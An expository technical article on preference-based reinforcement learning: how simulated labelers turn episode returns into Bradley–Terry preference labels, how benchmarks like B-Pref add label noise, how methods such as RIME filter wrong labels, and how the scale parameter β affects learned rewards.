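# Preference labels made from episode returns, and their limits over long trajectories

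## Returns, trajectories and preference labels

Preference-based reinforcement learning trains a system on comparisons, in which a judge looks at two stretches of the system's behaviour and picks the better one. From hundreds or thousands of these choices, a learning algorithm can infer what sort of behaviour to aim for. The method suits tasks that people can judge by watching but would struggle to score or demonstrate. The judge is nominally a person, but in much published work it is a few lines of code that add up a score the researchers already had and pick the stretch with the higher total. Whether such a choice deserves trust depends on what it is taken to show, and stating that exactly requires some terms from ordinary reinforcement learning.

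### States, rewards and returns

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment step by step. At each step, the agent takes an action in the current state, and the environment moves to a new state, often partly by chance, and returns a number called the reward. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. The state is the image on the screen (or a stack of recent images), the actions are the moves open to the player's avatar, and the reward is the points the game awards. A policy is a rule for acting that gives each available action a probability in every state.

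A trajectory is a recorded sequence of states and actions. An episode is a complete one, from start to end, and a segment is a stretch of consecutive steps cut out of an episode. The return of an episode is the sum of its rewards, which in its general form reads

R = r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and reduces the weight of later rewards. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37 percent of its undiscounted value. Researchers who make preference labels mostly use the plain sum of rewards, which weights every step equally, so γ is 1 below unless stated otherwise. The partial return is the same sum over only the steps in a segment.

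A return describes one trajectory. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) gives the usual measure of a policy's quality, J(π), which is the expected return of policy π, averaged over the possible starting states, the chance events in the environment and the policy's own random choices. One policy is better than another when its J is higher. The same policy may collect 30 points in one episode and 50 in the next, so a single return is one draw from a distribution whose mean is J.

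### Labels and the model that explains them

All of this presupposes a reward function, and for many tasks nobody knows how to write one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg, where it is unclear how to compute a reward from the robot's sensor readings that would reward only the intended behaviour. The researchers instead had contractors watch pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and say which they preferred, that the two were equally good, or that they could not compare them. Each answer took three to five seconds on average. Earlier researchers had also learned from comparisons, sometimes of whole trajectories. The 2017 work scaled this up, and between half an hour and five hours of human time was enough for most of a set of Atari games and simulated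 robots with dozens of moving parts.

Each answer becomes a preference label, a record of which of two trajectories the judge preferred. One can write it as a number μ, which is 1 if the judge chose trajectory 1, 0 for trajectory 2, and ½ for a tie. Christiano and colleagues excluded pairs that a contractor could not compare from the data.

A label contains no rewards, so learning from it takes an assumption about how rewards give rise to choices. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a statistical method for paired comparisons:

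P(1 preferred to 2) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β·gap))

The gap is the return of trajectory 1 minus the return of trajectory 2. The scale parameter β sets how strongly the gap affects the choice. With β = 1, the probability that trajectory 1 is preferred is 50 percent for a gap of 0, 73 percent for a gap of 1 and 99.3 percent for a gap of 5. Many papers write the formula as exp(β·R₁) / (exp(β·R₁) + exp(β·R₂)). Dividing top and bottom by exp(β·R₁) gives the form above. Christiano and colleagues compare the formula to the Elo system in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

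The names for β vary between papers and can mislead. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, a benchmark for these methods, call it a rationality constant. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, call β a temperature and multiply the return by it. Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, divide by their temperature, so it is the inverse of β. Dividing is the more common usage.

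Only the gap between the two sums enters the formula, so the labels do not fully determine the reward. Adding 10 to the reward of every step in two equally long segments raises both sums by the same amount and leaves every probability unchanged. Labels on such pairs therefore cannot fix the reward's zero point, and Christiano and colleagues rescaled their learned rewards to a mean of zero and a constant spread. The labels cannot fix the unit either, because doubling all rewards has the same effect as doubling β.

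The Bradley–Terry model has two separate jobs in this field, and it is easy to run them together. A program can use it to produce labels from a known reward. A learning algorithm can use it in the other direction, to find a reward that would explain labels it has received. In the second job the algorithm starts with a reward model, usually a neural network, that gives each step a number. It sums these numbers over both trajectories, puts the difference into the formula and obtains a predicted probability P̂ that trajectory 1 wins. Then it adjusts the network to reduce the cross-entropy loss, summed over all labeled pairs:

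loss = −Σ [ μ·log P̂ + (1 − μ)·log(1 − P̂) ]

If the model predicts 0.9 for trajectory 1 and the label agrees, the pair adds 0.11 to the loss. If the label disagrees, the pair adds 2.30, so confident mistakes are penalized heavily. The update from a pair is proportional to μ − P̂, the difference between the label and the prediction. A pair that the model already predicts correctly and with near certainty therefore changes the model very little.

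Once the reward model fits the comparisons, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains a policy to maximise the learned reward. Christiano and colleagues trained the reward model and the policy at the same time, so the improving policy kept supplying new clips for people to compare. Some methods need no separate reward model. Yang and colleagues, for example, rewrite the same cross-entropy loss so that minimising it produces a policy directly from the comparisons.

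### Why researchers compute the labels

Besides human contractors, Christiano and colleagues used a program they called a synthetic oracle. When the algorithm requested a comparison, the oracle immediately chose the clip with the higher true task reward. This is the simplest simulated labeler. Later papers also use the terms "scripted teacher" and "simulated teacher", and some of these teachers add noise, ties or errors to the basic rule.

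The most obvious reason to use labels from a known reward is that experiments with people are expensive. *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (2022) gives this reason and calls the approach standard. In a recent experiment, Zhou and Biyik compared five ways of learning a reward model, each with random and with actively chosen questions, on 12 tasks with 12 random seeds. Each run used 60 comparisons of 50-step segments, so the main comparison alone required 86,400 answers. At the pace of the 2017 contractors, people would need between 72 and 120 hours to give them, and would have to start again after every change to the method. A program answers immediately and applies the same rule when another laboratory repeats the experiment later.

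Lee and colleagues give another reason for using computed labels, which would hold even with an unlimited budget for human labels. Researchers cannot observe a person's reward function, so they cannot score exactly how well a policy trained on that person's labels serves them. With computed labels the true reward is known, and Lee and colleagues score a policy by dividing its average true return by the return that ordinary reinforcement learning reaches with that reward. A known reward also lets researchers plant faults and see whether an algorithm detects them. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026), which studies learning from several labelers of mixed reliability, uses synthetic labels in its experiments so that the true ranking of the trajectories and each labeler's reliability are known.

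Some algorithms take only comparisons as input. Existing tasks come with a reward but no comparisons, so testing such an algorithm on them requires converting the reward into comparisons. *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (2026) does this, using the reward only to build the test data and never giving the agent access to it.

Anyone who can compute returns already has the reward function and could train the policy on it directly. In these experiments, the researcher has the reward function but the learner does not. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) describes the procedure, in which the true reward function generates the labels, is hidden from the algorithm during learning, and is then used to score the result. Christiano and colleagues aimed only to come close to the performance of training on the true reward, without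 giving the learner access to it, because they meant the method for tasks where no reward function exists. The computed labels are a substitute for a person's, so a good result predicts how the algorithm would do with human labels only to the extent that the program's choices resemble people's.

A few systems use labels made from rewards alongside human comparisons rather than in place of them. *Fusing Rewards and Preferences in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for example, describes a learner that works on preference pairs and converts any numerical rewards it has into such pairs. The concern here is that the conversion can lose the size of the difference between rewards, since a gap of 0.1 and a gap of 100 can end up as the same label.

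### Three readings of a label

When a simulated labeler marks trajectory 1 as preferred, the label can be taken to mean that trajectory 1 collected more reward, that it came from the better policy, or that a person would like its behaviour more. The label supports some of these readings much better than others, but papers switch between them with little notice.

The claim that trajectory 1 collected more reward is true by construction, so there is nothing for an experiment to confirm. *Test-driven Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control* (Yu, Wu and Ke, 2025) defines one trajectory as preferred to another exactly when its return is at least as high. The only exception is for labelers that sample their answers from the Bradley–Terry model instead of always choosing the larger return. With β = 1 and a return gap of 1, such a labeler picks the trajectory with less reward 27 percent of the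 time, a rate that anyone who knows the gap and β can calculate.

We can only assume that the policy behind trajectory 1 is better, because "better" refers to the average J, while the label compares two particular runs. The winning run may have been lucky or may have started from an easier state. Knox and colleagues give the example of buying a lottery ticket, a poor decision that occasionally has a high return.

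Using returns to predict which behaviour a person would prefer also requires an assumption about psychology. Knox and colleagues found that nearly all the influential work of the preceding years assumed that people choose by the sum of rewards within a segment, which they consider a mistake. One of their examples compares two driving segments. In the first, a car speeds towards a brick wall, and the segment ends just before the crash. In the second, a car that was about to crash swerves away and only scrapes the wall, losing some reward. The first segment has the higher partial return, so a labeler that adds up rewards chooses it. That label correctly identifies the segment that has collected more reward so far, but it is useless as a guide to driving. Knox and colleagues suspect that most people would choose the second segment.

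How often people and reward functions disagree varies a good deal. In *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences*, Merk, Geles and colleagues (2025) had one person label 1,000 pairs of simulated drone manoeuvres and compared the labels with a reward function written for the same manoeuvre. Excluding ties, the two agreed on 60.7 percent of pairs, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. The annotator had designed the reward function, so ignorance of the task cannot explain the disagreement. But the study used a single annotator and a task where style matters a lot, so the figure may not hold for other tasks, such as opening a drawer with a robot arm.

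On more routine tasks, scripted labels seem to be a better substitute for human ones, at least when judged by the final policy. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports the same method trained on scripted and on human labels for seven simulated robot datasets. The average scores were 78.6 with scripted labels and 75.5 with human ones, although on one walking dataset the score was 17 points lower with human labels. Final scores can be similar even when the labels differ. *Preference Transformer* (2023) reports high rates of disagreement between human and scripted labels on all its tasks. Its own method did well with either kind, while two older methods did markedly worse with human labels. An experiment that used only scripted labels would have overstated how well the older methods work with human ones, which matters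 because researchers use such experiments mainly to compare methods. *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023) reports the opposite pattern for one method, which did much worse with scripted labels than with human ones, and concludes that the two kinds are not interchangeable.

### Two policies, 0.05 apart

A made-up example will help distinguish these readings when trajectories get long. Two policies each control a simulated walking robot. Policy A earns an average reward of 0.80 per step and policy B earns 0.75, so A leads by 0.05 per step. We stipulate that A is the better policy. We can't tell from these numbers whether a person watching the two robots would notice the difference or care about it.

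Suppose a simulated labeler compares 50-step segments from A and B, with β = 1. A's average return is 40 and B's is 37.5, a gap of 2.5. The Bradley–Terry model gives A's segment a 92.4 percent chance of winning at that gap, so about one label in 13 goes to B. In practice the gap would vary from pair to pair, but this calculation uses only the average for now.

If the labeler compares the two policies over 500 steps, A's total is 400 and B's is 375. With a gap of 25, the chance that the label goes to B falls to about one in 72 billion, although neither policy has changed and A's lead is still 0.05 a step.

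## How a return becomes a preference label

Turning returns into labels takes only a few lines of code. While the agent trains, a program stores its recent behaviour. Each time the learning algorithm is due more feedback, the program repeats four steps:

1. Draw two segments of equal length from the store.
2. Add up the true rewards in each.
3. Compare the two sums by a fixed rule.
4. Save the two segments with the label μ (1, 0 or ½) and throw the sums away.

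Lee and colleagues compare segments of equal length, using 50 steps for simulated walking robots and 25 for robot arms. A program can choose pairs at random or look for pairs where the current reward model's prediction is uncertain. On a four-legged walking task, the second approach led to better policies, although more of the pairs it selected were labeled as ties.

### Choosing the larger sum, or sampling

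Simulated labelers differ in the rule they use for the third step. The deterministic labeler sets μ = 1 if R₁ > R₂ and μ = 0 otherwise. Read literally, this rule favors trajectory 2 in an exact tie. That hardly matters when every step earns a slightly different reward. But if the only reward is a point for finishing the task, two failed segments both sum to zero, and the rule still labels the second as preferred.

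The sampling labeler puts the gap between the two returns into the Bradley–Terry formula to get a probability P. It then draws a random number between 0 and 1 and sets μ = 1 if the number is below P. As β grows without limit, the sampling labeler becomes the deterministic one, and at β = 0 its labels don't depend on the rewards.

### The B-Pref labelers

Lee and colleagues thought perfect labels an unrealistic test, because people hesitate, slip and forget. Their benchmark B-Pref therefore uses one program with several adjustable faults, which processes a pair in this order:

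- **Skip.** If max(R₁, R₂) < δ_skip, discard the pair, since neither segment contains much worth judging.
- **Tie.** If |R₁ − R₂| < δ_equal, set μ = ½.
- **Choose.** Otherwise sample from the Bradley–Terry model, with each sum replaced by Σγ^(H−t)·r_t, where t runs from 1 to the segment length H.
- **Slip.** Reverse the answer with a fixed probability.

The weighted sum represents a short-sighted judge who mostly remembers the end of a clip. The last step has weight 1 and earlier steps count for progressively less, whereas ordinary discounting shrinks later rewards. With γ = 0.9 and 50 steps, the first step has a weight of about 0.006, and the last ten steps hold 65 percent of the total weight.

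In their experiments, Lee and colleagues used six labelers, a perfect one and five with one fault each. Their published code sets β = 1 for the sampling labeler, a 10 percent chance that the mistake labeler reverses a label, and γ = 0.9 for the short-sighted labeler. Researchers still use these labelers. *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) applies all five faults to every pair, and *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) adapts them to binary feedback.

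The skip and tie thresholds need more care, because a gap of 1 may be large on one task and trivial on another. Lee and colleagues compute both from the same formula:

δ = (H/T)·R_avg·ε

T is the length of an episode, R_avg is the average return of the current policy, and ε is 0.1. Dividing R_avg by T gives the policy's average reward per step, and multiplying that by H gives the typical partial return of one segment. The threshold is a tenth of that amount.

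So δ grows in proportion to segment length. Take policies A and B from the earlier example, with 500-step episodes and A as the current policy, so that R_avg is 400. For 50-step segments, δ is 4 and the average gap is 2.5; for 500-step trajectories, δ is 40 and the average gap is 25. Both gaps count as ties. By contrast, the Bradley–Terry labeler with β = 1 favors B in one label in 13 at 50 steps and in practically none at 500.

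The threshold also rises as the agent improves. Early in training, when R_avg might be 50, δ for a 50-step segment is only 0.5, and a gap of 2 produces a definite label. Once R_avg reaches 400, the program would label the same two segments a tie. This adjusts the threshold to the agent's current performance, but it also makes the label depend on when the program compares the pair. The formula requires positive returns. If a typical segment sums to −100, δ is −10. A gap can't be negative, so ties never occur, and the skip rule discards nearly every ordinary pair.

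### One pair under every rule

For example, a five-step segment X has rewards 5, 4, 2, 1, 0, which sum to 12, and a five-step segment Y has rewards 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, which sum to 11. If episodes last 50 steps and the current policy averages a return of 120, δ is 1.2.

| Labeler | Calculation | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 12 > 11 | X |
| Bradley–Terry, β = 1 | gap of 1 | X with probability 73%, Y with 27% |
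| Mistake, 10% | 12 > 11, then a possible reversal | X with probability 90%, Y with 10% |
| Tie | 1 < 1.2 | tie |
| Skip | 12 > 1.2, so the pair stays | X |
| Short-sighted, γ = 0.9 | 8.72 < 9.71 | Y |

The short-sighted labeler always reverses the perfect label, because X collects its reward early and Y late. The mistake and Bradley–Terry labelers reverse it only sometimes. With a gap of 1, the Bradley–Terry labeler is wrong more often than the mistake labeler. If the gap were 10, the Bradley–Terry labeler would be wrong only about once in 22,000 times, while the mistake labeler would still be wrong one time in ten.

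With all the faults on, B-Pref's program would return a tie, because it checks for ties before it samples. If the agent were at an earlier stage, with an average return of 40, δ would be 0.4 and the pair would go on to the later steps. The short-sighted sums would then give X a 27 percent chance of being preferred, and the possible reversal would raise that to 32 percent.

### What the faults did to learning

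Researchers had mostly tested their algorithms with the perfect labeler. Lee and colleagues tested two algorithms with all six labelers. The first, PrefPPO, is their updated version of Christiano and colleagues' method. The second, PEBBLE, was published by Lee, Smith and Pieter Abbeel earlier in 2021. It lets the agent explore before any labels arrive, and recomputes the rewards of stored experience whenever the reward model changes. Over ten runs per setting, both algorithms did fairly well with the perfect labeler and with the labelers that declare ties or skip pairs. They often did badly with the mistake and Bradley–Terry labelers, the two that can give a wrong answer at random.

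Lee and colleagues reported these results mainly as charts. Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024) reran PEBBLE for *RIME* and reported the scores as numbers. The two walking tasks have a maximum return of 1,000, and the button task is scored by the percentage of successes.

| Labeler | Two-legged walker | Four-legged walker | Button press |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 877 | 620 | 100 |
| Tie | 931 | 743 | 100 |
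| Skip | 904 | 776 | 100 |
| Short-sighted | 763 | 623 | 99.8 |
| Mistake, 10% | 749 | 292 | 93.1 |
| Mistake, 20% | 490 | 171 | 21.6 |
| Mistake, 30% | 230 | 125 | 17.8 |

These are averages of five runs, and single runs on the four-legged task often differed by 100 points or more, so small differences mean little. The damage from mistaken labels is too large to put down to chance, since reversing one label in ten on that task cut the average return by more than half. The loss function partly explains this damage, because a random mistake can fall on a pair with very different returns. A good reward model gives the right answer a probability near 1 on such a pair, so the loss pushes the model hard towards the wrong answer.

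If anything, ties seem to have helped, and Lee and colleagues also saw this on the four-legged task. A likely reason is that a tie trains the reward model to keep the two sums close, which a label from the perfect labeler cannot do.

### Filtering out wrong labels

Cheng and colleagues designed RIME to find incorrect labels during training. It relies on the observation that neural networks tend to learn the general pattern in their data before they memorise the exceptions. A label that contradicts a partly trained reward model is therefore more likely than others to be incorrect.

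For a definite label, RIME measures the contradiction as −ln p, where p is the probability the reward model gives to that label. Suppose this loss is at most ρ on every correct label. The model then gives each correct label a probability of at least exp(−ρ), so a reversed label gets at most 1 − exp(−ρ), and its loss is at least −ln(1 − exp(−ρ)), or roughly −ln ρ + ρ/2 when ρ is small. RIME sets its cutoff at this bound plus some tolerance, because an improving agent keeps producing unfamiliar behaviour. The tolerance shrinks over training. RIME trains on labels whose loss is below the cutoff. If the loss exceeds 3·ln 10, meaning the model gave the label a probability below 0.001, RIME reverses the label and trains on the reversed version. It leaves out labels with losses in between.

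On the two-legged walker the cutoff settled at 0.97, so in the end RIME kept a label only if the reward model gave it a probability of at least 38 percent. The filter depends on the reward model's accuracy, and before training the model's predictions are uninformative. Cheng and colleagues therefore train it during the exploration phase to predict the agent's bonus for visiting new states, so that it doesn't start learning from labels with random weights.

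With 30 percent of labels reversed, RIME scored 741 on the two-legged walker using 1,000 labels, against 431 for PEBBLE. On button pressing, with 20,000 labels, RIME succeeded 80 percent of the time and PEBBLE 22 percent. A simpler method that drops a fixed share of the worst-fitting labels scored 572 on the walker and succeeded 74 percent of the time on button pressing, so most of the gain there came from discarding suspicious labels, whatever the method. On a running task, RIME was no better than PEBBLE when averaged over five error rates. Cheng and colleagues report that RIME failed at 45 percent errors on the walker and at 40 percent on the running task, even with ten times as many labels.

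In one test of RIME, five students with no background in robotics each gave 100 labels to teach a one-legged robot to do backflips. Nearly 40 percent of their labels disagreed with a reward function experts had written for the task. RIME still produced consecutive backflips and clearly outperformed PEBBLE.

The mistake labeler's errors suit this kind of filter unusually well because they fall on easy and hard pairs alike, and those on easy pairs are easy to spot. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, tested RIME on errors that depend on the trajectories. In one version, they reversed the labels of the pairs whose predicted returns were closest. With 30 percent errors on the running task, RIME scored 182, against 473 when the same share of errors fell at random. Concentrated errors are not always worse, however. On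 the two-legged walker, RIME scored 498 with them and 363 with random errors. Across all the error types on the running task, RIME came first among four methods in 6 percent of settings, although the other three have no filter.

Which labels are wrong can matter more than how many. Li and colleagues had a small vision-language model compare images from a pole-balancing task, and it gave the wrong answer 46 percent of the time. The agent trained on its labels still ended with a return of −201 (closer to zero is better), compared with −2,237 when the same share of errors was random. Most of the model's mistakes involved images that looked alike, and mislabeling those does little harm to training.

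A later method, *TREND* (2025), trains three reward models that select trustworthy labels for one another. Li and colleagues report that it tolerates label error rates of up to 40 percent, but it needs a few expert demonstrations, which aren't available for some tasks.

### Labelling actions by estimated value

All these labelers start from rewards that the agent has already collected. The Dual-Feedback Actor, which Khorasani and colleagues introduced in *Fusing Rewards and Preferences in Reinforcement Learning*, compares two actions in one state by their Q-values. The Q-value Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. Many reinforcement learning algorithms already train a network, called a critic, to estimate it. The method makes a label as follows:

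1. Draw a stored state s and the action a that the agent took there.
2. Find the most similar other state in the store and take the action a′ that the agent chose in that state.
3. Ask the critic for Q(s, a) and Q(s, a′).
4. Mark the action with the higher value as preferred.

The policy then learns from the label without a reward model. The loss for each pair is −log σ(α·[log π(a⁺|s) − log π(a⁻|s)]), where σ is the logistic function, a⁺ is the preferred action, a⁻ is the other action and α is a positive constant. Minimising the loss makes a⁺ more probable relative to a⁻.

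Segments X and Y show how this differs from adding up rewards. Suppose both began in the same state with different first actions. X has the larger sum, but it ended with a reward of 0 per step, while Y ended with 4 per step. A critic that includes rewards after the fifth step might well rate Y's first action higher. Its label would apply only to that action, not to the other four steps.

Khorasani and colleagues prove a link to soft actor-critic, an algorithm that maximises reward plus a bonus for keeping the policy's choices random. If labels follow the Bradley–Terry model applied to the optimal Q-values, with scale β, the loss is smallest when π(a|s) is proportional to exp(β·Q(s, a)/α). Soft actor-critic has the same solution when its randomness bonus has weight α/β. The control experiments don't meet this condition because their labels always go to the higher Q-value. This corresponds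 to an infinite β, and in that limit the formula puts all the probability on the best action.

In those experiments, the Dual-Feedback Actor matched or beat soft actor-critic on six simulated control tasks, over 10 million steps and five random seeds, with smoother learning curves. On one task, a car that must build up momentum to climb a hill, soft actor-critic learned nothing with any settings the researchers tried, but the Dual-Feedback Actor succeeded. Searching for similar states made it slower, at 8 hours against 6.5 on a pole-balancing task. Khorasani and colleagues conclude that numerical rewards can be dropped without losing performance once the preferences agree with the optimal Q-values. The control results are weak evidence for that, because the preferences came from a critic trained on numerical rewards.

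A second experiment withheld the rewards from the learner and went back to comparing whole trajectories. The agent moved for 20 steps on a five-by-five grid where 40 percent of its moves went in reverse. For each pair of trajectories, 500 simulated annotators voted according to the Bradley–Terry model, and the majority decided the label. The method learned faster than two-stage methods that fit a reward model first, and came close to the performance of an algorithm with access to the true rewards. But a vote that large removes most of the randomness, so the labels were nearly those of the deterministic rule. When two returns differ by 0.1, a single annotator picks the higher one 52.5 percent of the time, while the majority of 500 picks it about 87 percent of the time.

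The weak point of Q-value labels is the critic, because its estimates are inaccurate early in training, whereas a sum of recorded rewards is exact from the start. Khorasani and colleagues list the label errors caused by inaccurate Q-values among the method's main limitations.

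## What the Bradley–Terry scale parameter does

β only multiplies the return gap, so multiplying every reward by ten and dividing β by ten leaves every label probability unchanged. The temperature is the inverse of β, so β, the temperature and the units of the reward all set the same scale. A value such as β = 1 can therefore be interpreted only if the reward's units are known.

Knox and colleagues, for example, taught people a delivery game in which each square of ordinary road costs one dollar. A simulated labeler with β = 1 that compares two routes a dollar apart picks the better one 73 percent of the time. Expressing the costs in cents makes the gap 100, and the same labeler almost never picks the worse route.

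Despite this, researchers often leave β out of the formula, which sets it to 1, or pick one fixed value, as *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) points out. B-Pref's tie and skip thresholds adjust when the reward units change, but its Bradley–Terry labeler keeps β at 1, so the same task produces noisier labels if its designer chose small rewards.

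For the two walking robots, take a pair of 50-step segments with a gap of exactly 2.5:

| β | Temperature | Probability of preferring A | Labels for B, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 56.2% | 438 |
| 1 | 1 | 92.4% | 76 |
| 10 | 0.1 | almost 100% | 0 (one in 72 billion) |

The odds that the labeler picks the better trajectory are exp(β·gap) to 1. Doubling β therefore squares the odds, and doubling the temperature takes their square root.

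### What the noise adds

Anyone who knows β can run the formula backwards and work out the gap from how often the labeler prefers A:

gap = ln(P / (1 − P)) / β

Suppose a labeler with β = 1 judges the pair above 1,000 times and picks A 924 times. The formula gives a gap of 2.5, with a standard error of 0.12. With β = 0.1, the standard error from 1,000 labels would be 0.64, because the answers are nearly random. With β = 10, all 1,000 labels would go to A, as they would if the gap were 250. For a given number of labels, the estimate is most precise when β·gap is about 2.4, which means the labeler picks the better trajectory about 92 percent of the time. A real labeler rarely judges the same pair twice, but a reward model can pool evidence from many pairs that contain similar steps.

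*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that unlimited labels determine the reward of every step that can occur, if the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model with a known β and the labeler compares stretches of any length. This is partly because the labeler may compare a single step with an empty stretch, whose return is zero. How often the labeler prefers the step then gives its reward. Labels that only compare segments of equal length can't fix the zero point of the reward, because they don't include this comparison.

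If the labeler compares only whole trajectories, the labels don't fully determine the reward function. Suppose we assign a number to every state, then add to each step's reward the number of the state the agent enters minus the number of the state it leaves. Without discounting, the numbers for intermediate states cancel when the rewards are summed. If all starting states have the same number and all final states have zero, every return shifts by the same amount, so the differences between returns don't change. Reinforcement learning researchers call this potential shaping, and have long known that it never changes which policies are best.

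Noiseless labels contain less information about the reward than noisy ones, because a noisy labeler's rate of mistakes depends on the size of the gap between the two returns. Noiseless labels give only the order of the returns. Skalse and colleagues show that this order always leaves the reward's overall size undetermined, and that in some environments it leaves far more undetermined, including the relative sizes of two rewards.

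That information can decide which policy is best. In an example from Knox and colleagues, an agent can take a safe action with a reward of 0 or a risky one that yields 11 or −10 with equal probability. The risky action averages 0.5, so the agent should take it. If the higher reward is 9 instead of 11, the risky action averages −0.5 and the agent should take the safe one. A noiseless labeler gives the same labels in both cases because it prefers winning to the safe outcome, and the safe outcome to losing.

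A labeler with β = 0.1 would prefer the safe outcome to the loss 73.1 percent of the time. It would prefer the win to the safe outcome 75.0 percent of the time if the win has a return of 11, and 71.1 percent if it has a return of 9. A learner can therefore distinguish these two wins, but separating 75.0 from 73.1 percent takes about 4,000 labels of each pair. With β = 1, the labels could still provide this information in principle, but collecting enough of them is hardly practical. The labeler would choose the safe outcome over a win of 11 only once in 60,000 comparisons, and the loss over the safe outcome once in 22,000.

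### Noise of another form

Knox and colleagues object to algorithms that work only because the errors in the labels have one exact mathematical form. Researchers usually add noise to represent human error, and Knox and colleagues call relying on it "an undesirable crutch". They argue for labels based on segment regret, which measures how far the decisions in a segment fall short of optimal ones, partly because such labels identify the best policies with or without noise. Skalse and colleagues themselves warn that their result depends heavily on the precise form of the noise and on infinite data.

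B-Pref's mistake labeler illustrates the objection because it prefers the better trajectory 90 percent of the time, whatever the gap. A learner that assumes Bradley–Terry noise with β = 1 would estimate both a gap of 0.1 and a gap of 100 as 2.2. These estimates are also inconsistent with each other. If A beats B by 2.2 and B beats C by 2.2, A should beat C by 4.4 and win 98.8 percent of the time, but the labeler still prefers A only 90 percent of the time.

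The objection is weaker when a program makes the labels, because its noise can have exactly the assumed form. But the learner then gets information from the program's mistakes about the size of the gaps in return, and a person's mistakes may not contain that information. This is another reason to be wary of good results with such a labeler.

One response is to avoid assuming a particular link function, the curve that turns a gap in return into a preference probability. The Bradley–Terry model uses the logistic curve. *Sign-SZPO* (2025) presents a method for preference-based reinforcement learning with provable guarantees when the link function is unknown.

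### When the labeler and the learner use different values

A learner has to assume some value of β, which may differ from the labeler's. Suppose the labeler has β = 10 and the learner assumes β = 1. To reproduce the label frequencies, the learned gaps must be ten times the true ones, so the learned reward is ten times too large. In general, the learned reward is scaled by the labeler's β divided by the learner's.

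An error in the reward's scale often does no harm. A reward ten times too large multiplies every policy's expected return by ten, so the best policy stays the best. Knox and colleagues mostly ignore the temperature for this reason. When they tested how well different models predict human choices, they fitted a separate scale factor for each model so that no model scored worse merely because of its units. Christiano and colleagues rescale learned rewards to a constant spread, which also removes errors of scale.

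With noiseless labels, no finite reward minimizes the Bradley–Terry loss. Once a reward model ranks every pair correctly, doubling all its rewards always lowers the loss, so the rewards keep growing until training stops or something else limits them. In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL without Environment Sampling*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) avoid this by dropping the Bradley–Terry loss for noiseless labels. They describe each trajectory by a few features and search for weights between −1 and 1 that rank all labeled pairs correctly.

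### When the size of the reward changes the policy

A wrong scale does change the result if training weighs the learned reward against something else, such as soft actor-critic's bonus for randomness. If two actions have returns that differ by 1 and the bonus has weight 1, the best policy under this objective picks the better action 73 percent of the time. That rises to 99.995 percent if the learned reward is ten times too large, and falls to 52.5 percent if it is ten times too small. Skalse and colleagues find that multiplying the reward by a positive constant leaves the ordinary best policies unchanged but can change a policy trained with a randomness bonus.

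The same happens when training penalises the policy for moving away from a reference policy, usually by an amount called the KL divergence. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, had to choose the weight of such a penalty for several comparison methods. For the KL penalty, the candidates they tried ran from 0.008 to 0.8 in a small gridworld and from 0.00005 to 0.005 in a traffic simulation. A weight that suits one reward scale can be far too strong or too weak for another. (In direct preference optimization, a method for training language models, β is the weight of this penalty.)

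Extra terms in the reward model's own loss cause a similar problem. Knox and colleagues note that one can't simply rescale the reward, because rescaling also changes those terms. For example, if the loss penalises large rewards, setting β too small means the model must output larger rewards to fit the same labels, which increases the penalty. In such cases, it makes sense to adjust the temperature separately.

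Adding a learned reward to a known one is riskier still. A delivery robot might have a known reward for speed and a courtesy reward learned from labels about courtesy alone. Route 1 scores 10 for speed and 0 for courtesy. Route 2 scores 7 for speed and 4 for courtesy, so its total is higher, 11 to 10. If the labeler's β was half what the learner assumed, the learned courtesy reward is half its true size. Route 2's total then falls to 9, and the robot chooses route 1.

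Labelers with different values of β can't share one correction. Suppose half the labels come from a labeler with β = 0.1 and half from one with β = 10, and the learner treats them all as coming from β = 1. At a gap of 2.5, the better trajectory wins 78 percent of the time overall, from which the learner infers a gap of 1.3. At a gap of 25, it wins 96 percent of the time, and the learner infers a gap of 3.2. The larger gap is ten times the smaller, but the learner estimates it as only two and a half times as large. The learner still ranks the trajectories correctly, so this may not matter where outcomes are certain, but it could reverse the decision in a gamble like the one above.

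The problem gets worse if each labeler sees a different part of the task. If a consistent labeler judges only how a robot behaves in the kitchen and an erratic one judges only how it behaves in the hall, the learned rewards for the kitchen will be too large relative to those for the hall. The robot will then give the kitchen too much weight when it has to choose between them.

### Too high a β does more damage than too low a β

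Ghosal and colleagues measured the effect of assuming the wrong β. In their simulated grid worlds, the reward depended on the colours of the cells. The learner assigned probabilities to 1,000 candidate reward functions and updated them after five pieces of feedback. One version always assumed β = 1, one was given the true value, and one estimated it beforehand from 20 answers about four known reward functions. When the feedback was very noisy, the version that assumed β = 1 did much worse than the version that estimated β, which did nearly as well as the version given the true value. Assuming too low a β did much less damage than assuming too high a β.

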